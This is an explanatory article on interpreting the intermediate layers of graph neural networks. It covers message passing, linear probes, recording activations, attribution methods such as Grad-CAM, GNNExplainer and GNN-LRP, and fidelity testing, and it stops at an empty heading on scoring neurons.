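# Interpreting the intermediate layers of graph neural networks

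## What the layers of a graph neural network hold and how activations are collected

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes on graphs, which are data made up of nodes and edges between pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a citation network, the nodes are documents and the edges are citations. A weather model can treat points on a mesh around the globe as nodes. Like other deep networks, a GNN has a stack of layers. Each layer gives every node a vector of numbers, called the node's embedding, and the next layer computes new embeddings from these. In most designs, only the last layer's embeddings feed directly into the output, and the earlier ones are intermediate. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions, but nobody specifies what the intermediate embeddings should mean.

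Interpreting the intermediate layers means finding out what those numbers represent. For example, one might rise whenever an atom is in a ring, or whenever a mesh point is under a storm. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) point out in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* that most work on explaining GNNs has focused instead on which input nodes or edges mattered for a prediction. They also give a reason why interpreting the layers is especially hard for graphs. Images have a pixel grid and texts have a word order, but graphs have no fixed coordinate system that carries over from one input to the next.

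### Graphs and message passing

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) gives a general definition of the input. A graph has a set of nodes, each with a vector of attributes, a set of edges, each with its own attributes plus a sender node and a receiver node, and one global attribute for the whole graph. In the paper's running example of rubber balls joined by springs, the balls are nodes with position, velocity and mass, the springs are edges with spring constants, and the gravitational field is the global attribute. Many GNNs omit the global attribute. GNN researchers call the input vectors "node features" and "edge features", but interpretability researchers use "feature" in a different sense, discussed below.

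The layers themselves nearly all follow one scheme, message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models were instances of it. Write $h_v^t$ for the embedding of node $v$ after $t$ layers, $N(v)$ for its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ for the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. Then one layer computes

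$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\; \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t(h_u^t, h_v^t, e_{uv})\Big).$$

The function $M_t$ produces one message per neighbour, the sum combines the messages into a single vector $m_v^{t+1}$, and $U_t$ merges that vector with the node's current state $h_v^t$. The initial state $h_v^0$ is the node's input features. Training sets the weights inside $M_t$ and $U_t$. Some designs use a mean, maximum or minimum instead of the sum; the operation only has to accept any number of neighbours and give the same result regardless of their order.

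A GNN applies the same $M_t$ and $U_t$ at every node, so one trained GNN can run on graphs of different sizes. This also means that a single neuron has one activation for each node of an input graph, as He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) explain in *MINAR*. On a molecule, for example, neuron 12 has a separate activation for each atom.

Three architectures recur in this literature, and they differ in how they aggregate. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN). It sums the vectors of a node and its neighbours after dividing each by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of edges, counting an added edge from each node to itself). It then applies a weight matrix and a nonlinearity. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced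 the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds the unweighted sum of the neighbours' vectors to a scaled copy of the node's own and passes the total through a small multi-layer network. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which takes a weighted sum. A learned function of the two nodes' vectors sets each weight, and the weights over a neighbourhood add up to one.

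The choice of aggregation limits what a layer can hold. Xu and colleagues proved that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbour vectors, including repeats, while a mean preserves only their proportions and a maximum ignores how often each one occurs. Suppose one atom has one neighbour and another has three, and all four neighbours are carbons with the same vector. A mean or a maximum over neighbours returns the same result for both atoms. If the input features do not already encode the count, the next layer will not contain a "number of carbon neighbours" feature for any analysis method to find.

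Edges can carry embeddings too. In *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates for Predicting Properties of Molecules* (2018), every edge has a hidden state, which the network recomputes at each step from the edge's previous state and the states of the two nodes it joins. The weather model GraphCast also updates edges, and in each step it updates them before the nodes.

Many deeper GNNs use residual updates, in which each layer computes a change and adds it to the old embedding. In the simplest form, $h_v^{t+1} = h_v^t + m_v^{t+1}$. The embedding after layer 8 is then the sum of the input encoding and eight contributions, so a property found there may have been added by layer 2 and carried forward.

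A network that labels single nodes can use the last layer's embeddings directly. A network that predicts something about a whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, must first combine all the node embeddings into one vector, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum. This step is called pooling or readout. The standard form pools only the final layer. GIN pools every layer separately and concatenates the results because, in its designers' experience, features from earlier layers sometimes generalise better. The intermediate layers of such a model therefore affect the prediction directly as well as through later layers.

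### Four nodes in a row

A path of four nodes, 1–2–3–4, illustrates the effect of depth. Each node holds a single number, and each layer replaces that number with the average of the node's own number and its neighbours' numbers, without weights or a nonlinearity. The input is 1 at the first node and 0 elsewhere.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
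| Layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.417 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | 0.347 | 0.269 | 0.130 | 0.056 |

In layer 1, node 1 averages 1 and 0, and node 2 averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 0.333. Node 3 averages only zeros, so it stays at zero. In layer 2, node 3 averages 0.333, 0 and 0. Node 4 stays at zero until layer 3.

The set of nodes that can influence a node's embedding at a given layer is its receptive field, and it grows by one step per layer. After two layers the receptive field of node 4 is nodes 2, 3 and 4. Changing the first input from 1 to a million would leave node 4 at exactly zero. So if an analysis of node 4 at layer 2 seems to recover the value at node 1 across many inputs, the two must be linked in the data: perhaps nodes 1 and 2 tend to have similar inputs, and the analysis is picking up node 2. (Input features can also stretch the field a little. A node that starts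 out with its own degree as input already carries a fact about its neighbourhood before any layer has run.)

The receptive field of a node contains the nodes that can influence it. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure of how much each one does. The influence of node $y$ on node $x$ is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of $x$'s final embedding with respect to $y$'s input. The paper proves that for a GCN with averaging, under a simplifying assumption about which nonlinearities are active, the relative influences on $x$ match, in expectation, a random walk that starts at $x$ and at each step is equally likely to stay put or move to any one of the current node's neighbours. The example in the table has no nonlinearities, so the match holds there without any assumption. A walk from node 3 reaches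 node 1 in two steps with probability 1/3 × 1/3, which is the 0.111 at node 3 in layer 2. Residual connections make the walk lazy, meaning that it stays where it is more often.

The neighbourhood that "layer 4" covers can vary in size, even within a single graph. In the densely linked core of a social network, a random walk spreads over almost the whole network in a few steps, while in the sparse outskirts it stays near its starting point. After the same number of layers, an embedding in the core therefore describes something close to the whole network, and one in the outskirts describes a handful of nodes. (If the four-node averaging continues, every number settles at 0.2 and the nodes no longer differ.) A single step can also cover a long physical distance. GraphCast's mesh combines coarse and fine meshes, so some edges span large parts of the globe and can carry information that far in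 one step.

### Features and probes

The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, which is one entry of the node embedding. If each embedding has 64 entries, the layer has 64 neurons, and each neuron assigns a number to every node of every graph. A neuron is a feature if that number tracks a property a person can describe.

But the properties a network represents may not line up with single entries of the embedding. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Pertl and colleagues treat a feature as a *direction*, a vector $w$ of length one in the embedding space. Its activation at node $v$ is the dot product $w^\top h_v$. A neuron is the special case where $w$ has a 1 in one entry and zeros everywhere else. A property might correspond to 0.6 times neuron 3 minus 0.8 times neuron 40, and a researcher who looks through neurons one at a time will probably miss it.

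One way to find a direction is a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a chosen property from the embeddings while the network stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique on image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. For a property with several classes the probe is

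$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where the softmax turns scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property it reduces to $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $w$, scaled to length one, is the feature direction. The vector $h$ can be one node's embedding or the pooled vector of a graph. Only $W$ and $b$ (or $w$ and $b$) receive training. The fitting problem is convex, so there are no bad local minima to get stuck in, and a poor score cannot be put down to an unlucky start. The score that counts is the one on held-out data.

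A good probe score shows that the property is linearly readable at that layer. It does not show that the network uses the property, or that training put it there. In a small digit classifier, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random initial weights. The random-weight control therefore repeats the analysis on an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the score is left for training to explain. This control is especially important for GNNs, because averaging over neighbours gathers information about the neighbourhood whatever the weights are.

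GNNs also differ from image classifiers in that a deeper layer can give a single node new information about the input. Alain and Bengio note that no layer of a feed-forward network can add information about the input, but they still found that deeper layers gave better probes. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error on validation images dropped from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block, because the layers rearrange the information they already have until a linear model can use it. In a GNN, the graph as a whole gains no information either, but node 3 of the path does, since its number depends on node 1's input at layer 2 and not at layer 1. So when a node-level probe improves with depth, the layers may have made the property easier to read, or the property may have only just come within the node's receptive field, which is the first thing to check.

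### Recording the activations

Probes, sparse autoencoders and most other methods start from a large table of recorded activations, which takes a few steps to produce.

1. Freeze the model. The weights stay fixed, and random components such as dropout (which switches off neurons at random during training) go off, so that the same graph always gives the same numbers.
2. Attach a hook to the layer. A hook is a small function that the software runs whenever the layer finishes, and it copies the output without changing it.
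3. Run the dataset through the model, one forward pass per graph. No labels are necessary at this stage.
4. Store one row per node, with one column per neuron. For a layer with edge states, store one row per edge as well, and for a pooled layer one row per graph.
5. Next to every row, keep the identifier of the graph and of the node, and with them the node's type and any labels.
6. Divide the rows into a training part and a test part by graph.

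Without the identifiers recorded in the fifth step, the table is close to useless. Software usually merges many small graphs into one batch, and afterwards it is impossible to tell from the values alone which atom of which molecule a row came from. The identifiers also let researchers follow one node from layer to layer.

The table of activations tends to be long and narrow. In the fluid-flow simulator of *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), a row has 128 numbers, so a probe on it needs only 128 weights and a constant. By contrast, Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers whose early layers hold up to a few million numbers per image, so they had to fit probes on random subsets of those numbers. The difficulty with GNNs is the number of rows. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) extracted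 2.39 billion rows for each layer of GraphCast.

The sixth step is needed because those rows are far from independent. Two neighbouring nodes have receptive fields that mostly coincide. In the path, after two layers, node 1 draws on nodes 1 to 3 and node 2 draws on all four. A random shuffle of the rows may put node 1 in the training part and node 2 in the test part, so the probe can score well by recognising a graph from its training data. This leak is worse when the label belongs to the whole molecule and is copied onto each of its atoms, because the probe can then score very well by memorising molecules.

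Splitting by graph removes this, but it requires a dataset with more than one graph. The protein-interaction dataset that Veličković and colleagues used has 24 graphs, one per human tissue, and they kept 20 for training, 2 for validation and 2 for testing. The citation dataset Cora is a single graph of 2,708 documents, so any split cuts through a connected network. The receptive fields of two nodes after $k$ layers are disjoint only if the nodes are more than $2k$ steps apart. In a two-layer model, a test node would therefore have to be at least five steps from every training node to avoid overlap. Few researchers enforce this distance, so probe scores on Cora should be discounted somewhat.

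Separate graphs can also be nearly identical, as with weather snapshots taken six hours apart on the same mesh. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) handles this by training the autoencoders on data from 1979–2017 and validating them on data from 2018–2021. For molecules, the equivalent would be to keep all molecules that share a skeleton on the same side of the split. It also helps to know which graphs the GNN was trained on, since its embeddings may separate the classes more cleanly on those graphs than on new ones.

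### Which nodes fill the sample

Sampling rows at random from the table over-represents large graphs, because the table has one row per node. If 90 graphs have 10 nodes each and 10 graphs have 1,000 each, the table has 10,900 rows, and 10,000 of them come from the ten large graphs. About 92% of a random sample would then come from large graphs, so the features that appear typical of the layer would mostly reflect a tenth of the dataset.

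Common node types crowd out rare ones in the same way. For tropical cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette counted roughly 10,000 mesh nodes without a cyclone for each node with one. A probe that always predicts "no cyclone" would be right 99.99% of the time. They therefore weighted the loss so that the positive and negative rows each contribute half in total. Capping the rows per graph or setting a fixed quota per node type has a similar effect during sampling.

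Testing on a balanced sample, though, can overstate how reliable a detector's alarms are. If a detector catches every cyclone node and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, 99% of its alarms are right on a sample with equal numbers of each. On the real globe, with 10,000 negatives per positive, it raises about 100 false alarms for each true one, and only about 1% are right. It therefore makes sense to fit on balanced rows and test on rows in their natural proportions.

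Reweighting cannot fix some gaps in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory, explains that without extra assumptions, a method that only learns to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate two properties that always occur together in them. For example, if every ring in a set of molecules is aromatic, a direction for "ring" and a direction for "aromatic" look the same in the data, and the researcher can only guess which name is right. Adding molecules with non-aromatic rings would settle it. The choice of graphs to run is therefore part of the experiment, because the contrasts in the dataset determine how accurately a feature can be named.

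### Where in the layer to read

"The activations of layer 3" is still ambiguous, because a layer has several stages. Typically it aggregates, multiplies by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinearity, most often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. If two nodes have values of −2 and −0.1 at some neuron before the ReLU, both have 0 after it, and the difference between them is lost at that neuron. Activations collected before the nonlinearity therefore retain more information, while those collected after it are what the next stage receives. Neither choice is correct in general, but the two can give different probe scores, so a comparison between layers is meaningful only if the activations come from the same stage of each. Alain and Bengio put probes on both sides of every nonlinearity in their digit classifier, and in the untrained network the first ReLU alone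 accounted for the largest drop in error.

When a layer uses residual updates, one can also choose to record either the change it computes or the running total after that change is added. Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, record the total, taking GraphCast's node vectors at the end of each step, after normalisation and the residual addition. To find what one step contributed, one would record the change instead, or subtract the previous step's total from the current one.

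Pooling makes the biggest difference because it turns many rows into one. If the 1 in the earlier path example moves from node 1 to node 2, the nodes hold (0.417, 0.389, 0.222, 0.167) after two layers instead of (0.417, 0.278, 0.111, 0). The node rows differ between the two inputs, but maximum pooling gives 0.417 for both. Mean pooling separates them, giving 0.299 for the new input and 0.201 for the original, but it no longer shows which node held which value.

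A direction found before pooling also behaves differently afterwards, depending on the pooling operation. With mean pooling, its activation on the pooled vector is the average of its activations over the nodes. If a motif activates the direction with strength 1 on one node in a hundred and not at all on the others, the pooled activation is 0.01, and a graph-level probe may well miss a motif that is obvious at the node level. Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each neuron separately, so the value of neuron 3 can come from one node and that of neuron 40 from another. The pooled vector may then match no node in the graph, and a direction that mixes the two neurons can be strongly active even though no single node activated it.

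## Attributing a molecular prediction through the layers

A molecule classifier takes a graph of atoms and bonds and returns a number, such as a 95% probability that the molecule causes mutations in bacteria. Feature attribution divides that prediction into shares and assigns them to atoms, bonds or routes through the network, so that a chemist can see which parts of the molecule produced it. Three methods from 2018 to 2020 cover the main approaches, and they differ a lot in how much they reveal about the layers between the input and the output.

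### Learned masks

The most direct test of whether a bond matters is to delete it and see if the prediction survives. But bonds can matter in combination, and a molecule with 30 bonds has about a billion subsets to try. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, replaced this search with an optimisation. Each bond gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales the messages that pass along it, and gradient descent looks for the mask that best preserves the prediction:

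$$\min_M \; -\log P\big(\hat{y} \;\big|\; A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big).$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every bonded pair of atoms, and $X$ holds the input features. $M$ is the table of numbers to learn, while the model's weights stay fixed. $\sigma$ maps each entry of $M$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $\hat{y}$ is the class the model originally predicted.

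This objective alone does little to make the optimiser remove bonds, so the method adds a penalty on the sum of the mask values and another that pushes each value towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes the bonds with low mask values, and the remaining bonds are the explanation. A second mask does the same for the input features. Zero can be a meaningful feature value (a formal charge of zero, for example), so Ying and colleagues fill the masked entries with values drawn from the data instead of setting them to zero.

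On synthetic graphs with labels determined by small planted motifs, GNNExplainer identified the motifs' edges more accurately than a gradient baseline and an attention baseline, by 17.1% on average and by 43.0% on the hardest dataset. However, the maximum size of each explanation was set to the size of the planted motif, which nobody would know for an unfamiliar molecule. In the paper's examples from MUTAG, a set of 4,337 molecules labeled for mutagenicity, the mask kept a carbon ring and the groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic.

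The mask has one value per bond, shared by every layer. It can show that the bond between a nitrogen and a ring mattered, but not whether the bond mattered in the first layer, where it links two atoms, or in the third, where it links two embeddings that each describe a whole neighbourhood.

### Gradients at a chosen layer

Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition, uses the activations of a particular layer. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it to graphs. Write $h^l_{v,k}$ for the activation of neuron $k$ at atom $v$ after layer $l$, $N$ for the number of atoms, and $y$ for the model's score for the class in question. The method first computes a weight for each neuron and then a score for each atom:

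$$\alpha^l_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h^l_{v,k}}, \qquad s^l_v = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^l_k\, h^l_{v,k}\Big).$$

Each neuron's weight is the average effect on the output of slightly increasing its activation. An atom scores highly if the neurons that raise the output are active at that atom, and the ReLU sets the scores of atoms that count against the class to zero. Up to scale, the inner sum is the activation of a direction in the embedding space. But the direction comes from the output's gradient, so it can change from molecule to molecule, and it may not match a property a chemist could name.

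If the network averages the atom embeddings after its last layer and applies a single linear layer to the result, the last-layer scores before the ReLU add up exactly to the class score, apart from any constant term. This makes the last layer a natural one to read attributions from. It is also the layer where each atom's embedding has taken in the most information from surrounding atoms.

The path of four nodes makes this concrete. Suppose the output is the mean of the four values after two layers, which is 0.201. All of it comes from the 1 at node 1, since the other inputs are zero. Grad-CAM gives the following scores:

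| Layer read | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.028 | 0 |

At layer 2, node 1 gets only about half of the credit, and node 3 gets some although its input was zero. Node 3's credit is correct because its embedding does contribute to the output, but what it contributes came from node 1. So a bright atom in a late-layer heat map marks the centre of an important neighbourhood, and the atom itself may be irrelevant. (The input row adds up to 0.25 instead of 0.201 because Grad-CAM applies the average gradient to every node, and node 1's own gradient is below the average.)

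Pope and colleagues trained networks with three graph convolutional layers on three sets of molecules and compared maps from the last layer with maps averaged over all three layers. For each molecule they drew one map per class (for example, "crosses the blood-brain barrier" and "does not"). With the last layer alone, more than 99.9% of the highlighted atoms appeared in only one of the two maps. With the average over layers, this share fell to between 29% and 44%. The near-perfect separation may have little to do with chemistry, though. If a two-class model scores its classes in nearly opposite ways, an atom that is positive for one class will be negative for the other, and the ReLU will remove it from one of the maps.

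In *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Graph Explainability*, Sortino, Contino and colleagues (2024) combined attributions from three layers of a seven-layer classifier that predicts whether a molecule inhibits CDK1, a protein that regulates the cell cycle. They applied Grad-CAM after layers 1, 3 and 7, left out the ReLU to keep negative contributions, and added up the three scores for each atom. For the drug dinaciclib, the layer-3 map highlighted a nitrogen that donates a hydrogen bond to the protein. The layer-7 map did not highlight that nitrogen, but it was needed to identify the aromatic and fat-soluble parts. The combined maps agreed with crystal structures or docking simulations for 17 of 19 known drugs, and maps from a single layer missed more of the known interactions.

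This is decent evidence that different depths highlight different chemistry, but weaker evidence that the maps explain why the classifier labels a molecule active. All 19 drugs were CDK1 inhibitors, so a method that highlighted hydrogen-bonding atoms and aromatic rings in any molecule might have done about as well. The classifier's published sensitivity of 0.954 and F1 score of 0.277 also imply roughly five false positives for every true positive, and maps for those false positives would have been a useful comparison.

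### Walks through the layers

Scoring atoms at any single layer leaves out how the layers interact. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that every layer takes the graph as input, not only the first, so the prediction depends on products of bonds from different layers. Their method, GNN-LRP, therefore assigns shares of the prediction to walks. A walk is a sequence of atoms, one for each stage of the network from the input to the last layer, in which each step either follows a bond or stays at the same atom.

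In the four-node path, node 1 has the value 0.417 after two layers. Two walks produce it:

- The walk 1-1-1 stays at node 1 throughout. Node 1 averages two values in each layer, so the input of 1 shrinks by a half twice: 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.
- The walk 1-2-1 goes to node 2 and comes back. Node 2 averages three values in the first layer and node 1 averages two in the second: 1 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.167.

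Three more walks end at node 1 (2-1-1, 2-2-1 and 3-2-1), but they contribute nothing because they start from inputs of zero. An attribution to input nodes would give all 0.417 to node 1. Attribution to walks also shows that 40% of it passed through node 2, so deleting the edge between the two nodes would have changed how the value was computed.

A real network has weight matrices and nonlinearities between the averages, so multiplying fractions is no longer enough. GNN-LRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and hands it back one layer at a time. Suppose neuron $k$ of node $v$ has received relevance $R_k$. In a graph convolutional network, the part that it passes to neuron $j$ of node $u$ in the layer below is

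$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{\lambda_{uv}\, h_j\, w^{\gamma}_{jk}}{\sum_{u'}\sum_{j' \in u'} \lambda_{u'v}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\gamma}_{j'k}}\; R_k, \qquad w^{\gamma}_{jk} = w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk}).$$

In this formula, $\lambda_{uv}$ is the weight of node $u$ in node $v$'s aggregation, $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is the trained weight from $j$ to $k$. With $\gamma = 0$, the denominator is the total input to neuron $k$, and the fraction is the share that came from $j$. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to positive contributions, which makes the result less noisy in deep networks. Ordinary LRP would add up the relevance that reaches each node from all the nodes above it, but GNN-LRP tracks relevance separately for each walk, so each walk gets its own score.

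A proof by Schnake and colleagues justifies the method for $\gamma = 0$. It shows that if the network is piecewise linear and scaling a layer's input scales that layer's output by the same factor, a Taylor expansion of the network's output in the edges splits the output completely into such terms. Networks with constant terms (biases) break the second condition, and then the shares no longer add up exactly.

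Their main chemical test used SchNet, a network that predicts molecular properties from atom types and the distances between atoms. They trained a version with three message-passing steps on 110,000 molecules. They defined energy so that molecules that are hard to break score higher. For paracetamol's energy, most of the relevance lay on walks that stayed at one atom or crossed one bond. On average across 1,000 molecules, double bonds contributed more than single bonds, and triple bonds more still, in line with their chemical strength. For the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread, the contributions formed a gradient from one pole of the molecule to the other.

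SchNet does not receive bond types as input, and Schnake and colleagues conclude that it has inferred them. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because bonds of higher order are usually shorter, and a network that only responded to distance could produce the same pattern. Attribution identifies the inputs that mattered for a prediction, but not which internal feature the network formed from them. For example, a mutagenicity classifier with a neuron for the NO₂ group could produce the same heat map as one that has separate neurons for nitrogen and oxygen and adds their activations at the end. Distinguishing the two requires examining the activations, for example with probes or rules over neurons, or attributing the prediction to the network's internal connections instead of its inputs.

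Walks also become too numerous to list as layers are added. The four-node path has 10 walks for one layer, 26 for two, 68 for three and 178 for four. For eight layers it has 8,362, and each further layer multiplies the number by about 2.6. The number grows much faster in denser graphs. Paracetamol has 20 atoms, so if every atom could send messages to every atom, including itself, three layers would allow 20⁴ = 160,000 walks. In its basic form, GNN-LRP needs a separate backward pass for each walk.

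Later work avoids listing every walk. Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, compute the total relevance of all walks inside a chosen part of the graph by summing layer by layer, much as matrix multiplication sums over paths without writing them out. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the sums with maxima to find the most relevant walks. The search runs in polynomial time and is exact for walks between individual neurons, but it is only approximate for walks between nodes, which are the ones a chemist would want to see.

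Weather models would be a hard test of this. On a mesh where each node has six neighbours, ten layers allow 7¹⁰ walks into a single node, or about 280 million. Pruschke and Potthast (2026), at the German Meteorological Service (DWD), describe a first attempt in *Exploring Explainability for Graph-Based Weather Forecasting Models Using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They applied GNN-LRP to a toy model to find the most influential inputs and their locations on the globe. The toy model stands in for the service's AICON model, a message-passing network similar in design to GraphCast. Their conference abstract gives no numbers and calls the results preliminary and limited in scope, so it isn't yet evidence that GNN-LRP works on an operational forecast model.

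### Testing an explanation

A heat map can look chemically sensible and still misrepresent the model. The usual check is fidelity, which measures how the prediction changes after removing the parts an explanation marks as important, or after keeping only those parts.

Fidelity can easily mislead, as an early version of the measure shows. Pope and colleagues defined it as the drop in accuracy after hiding every atom with a score above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the toxicity dataset TOX21, a gradient method had the highest fidelity, at 0.53, compared with 0.11 for last-layer Grad-CAM. But the gradient method had scored more than 99% of the atoms above 0.01. Any classifier would do badly with those atoms hidden, because almost none of the molecule is left.

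Schnake and colleagues avoided the problem by adding or removing nodes one at a time. In the first of their two tasks, they start from an empty graph and add the nodes that the explanation ranks highest, so a good explanation raises the output quickly. In the second, they remove the lowest-ranked nodes first, and a good explanation keeps the output stable for as long as possible. The score is the average over the whole sequence. These are the results for SchNet, with the two properties on different scales:

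| Explanation | Energy, adding (higher is better) | Energy, removing (lower is better) | Dipole, adding (higher is better) | Dipole, removing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for input nodes | 10.39 | 5.44 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GNNExplainer | 10.41 | 5.43 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| Walks | 10.47 | 5.39 | 1.09 | 0.26 |
| Random order | 8.00 | 7.97 | 0.38 | 0.61 |

For the energy, walk scores outperform plain node scores by less than 1%, which hardly justifies the extra computation. For the dipole moment, the improvement is 25% when adding atoms. Schnake and colleagues suggest that the dipole involves longer-range interactions, which would explain why single-atom scores miss more of it. Across all their models, including classifiers for synthetic graphs, sentences and images, GNN-LRP had the best score in 13 of 14 comparisons. GNNExplainer had the best score in the other, which was on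 sentences. However, the method's inventors ran this benchmark, and the largest independent comparison did not include GNN-LRP.

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues made that comparison in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022; published in ACM Computing Surveys in 2025). They tested twelve explainers, including GNNExplainer and Grad-CAM, on eight GNN architectures and six synthetic datasets with known rules. In one dataset, a random graph belongs to the positive class if it contains a 3 × 3 grid. They analysed only models with at least 95% training accuracy, and only graphs that the model classified correctly.

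Their fidelity measure has two parts. Sufficiency, $F_{suf}$, is the fall in the predicted probability when the model sees only the explanation, so it should be near zero. Comprehensiveness, $F_{com}$, is the fall when the model sees everything except the explanation, so it should be near one. Both are averages over many thresholds for what counts as part of the explanation. For graph classification, Longa and colleagues combine them as

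$$F = \frac{2\,(1 - F_{suf})\,F_{com}}{(1 - F_{suf}) + F_{com}}.$$

If a model gives a probability of 0.95 for the full graph, 0.90 for the explanation alone and 0.15 for the rest of the graph, then $F_{suf}$ is 0.05, $F_{com}$ is 0.80 and $F$ is about 0.87. Plausibility, which was measured separately, is how well the explanation matches the motif a person would expect.

No explainer was best on every task. Methods that score edges did better than methods that score nodes on graph classification, but worse on node classification. SubgraphX, which searches through connected subgraphs, had the best average rank across architectures on both measures for graph classification. Among the architectures, GIN was the hardest to explain in the graph tasks but had the highest fidelity in the node tasks. The rankings somewhat overstate how well the explainers perform, because they count only the best-scoring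 class for each combination of dataset, model and explainer.

The more useful results are those where fidelity and plausibility disagree. In one dataset, graphs of the first class contain either a grid or a five-node "house", and graphs of the second class contain both. For the second class, the two measures rose and fell together. For the first, explanations that matched the expected motif mostly had low fidelity, and the faithful ones included parts of the random background. Longa and colleagues attribute this to what they call laziness, where the network learns to recognise one class and predicts the other by default. They found signs of it even when the classes were symmetric, with a blue house in one and a green house in the other. Each combination of model and explainer did well on only one colour.

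In another dataset, the class depends on how many star-shaped motifs a graph contains. Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks the stars alone, without the random graph around them. Every network predicted the class for three or four stars, even when given only one or two. They conclude that the stars are not enough to account for the predictions. But the training data contained nothing like a few disconnected stars, so the networks may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. The same doubt applies to fidelity in general, because deleting half of a molecule's atoms usually leaves a graph unlike those the classifier has handled before.

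A lazy molecule classifier can learn to separate toxic from harmless molecules by detecting a few toxic groups and calling everything else harmless. It then predicts "harmless" because no toxic group is present, but a heat map for that prediction will still highlight some atoms, since the attribution method always returns scores. It therefore makes sense to measure fidelity separately for each class before interpreting the highlighted atoms.

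## Naming single neurons and groups of neurons in graph classifiers

To find out whether a mutagenicity classifier has a neuron for the NO₂ group, researchers have to compare each neuron's activations on many molecules with properties people can describe. Two studies were among the first to do this systematically for GNNs. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) named single neurons. *On GNN explainability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2024; the journal version dates from 2022) described groups of neurons that are active together.

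### Matching a neuron to a formula

The method for naming single neurons comes from image recognition. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, took the pixels where a neuron was most active and searched for the combination of labels that best described them. For one neuron, this was "(water or river) and not blue". Xuanyuan and colleagues did the same with nodes instead of pixels. For each dataset, they wrote a list of concepts, or simple yes-or-no properties of a node. The list for MUTAG has 28, including "is a carbon", "is next to a nitrogen" and "has exactly three neighbours".

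A threshold turns the neuron's activations into a set of nodes. Let $M_G$ be the nodes of graph $G$ where neuron $k$ exceeds the threshold, $C_G$ the nodes that fit concept $C$, and $h_{v,k}$ the neuron's activation at node $v$. The score of the concept is

$$\mathrm{score}(C,k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{|C_G \cap M_G|}{|C_G \cup M_G|} \cdot \frac{\sum_{v \in C_G \cap M_G} h_{v,k}}{\sum_{v \in G} h_{v,k}}.$$

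The first fraction is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on the nodes in both sets. The score is the product of the two fractions, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

The candidates are simple concepts and their negations, joined by "and" and "or". There are too many combinations to try all of them, so the method uses a beam search. It scores all the simple concepts, keeps the best ten, extends each by one more concept, keeps the best ten again, and so on. For every candidate, it tries several thresholds and keeps the highest score. Mu and Andreas instead used one threshold per neuron for the image classifier, set at the level the neuron's activation exceeds on 0.5% of pixels.

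### Scoring a neuron on ten atoms

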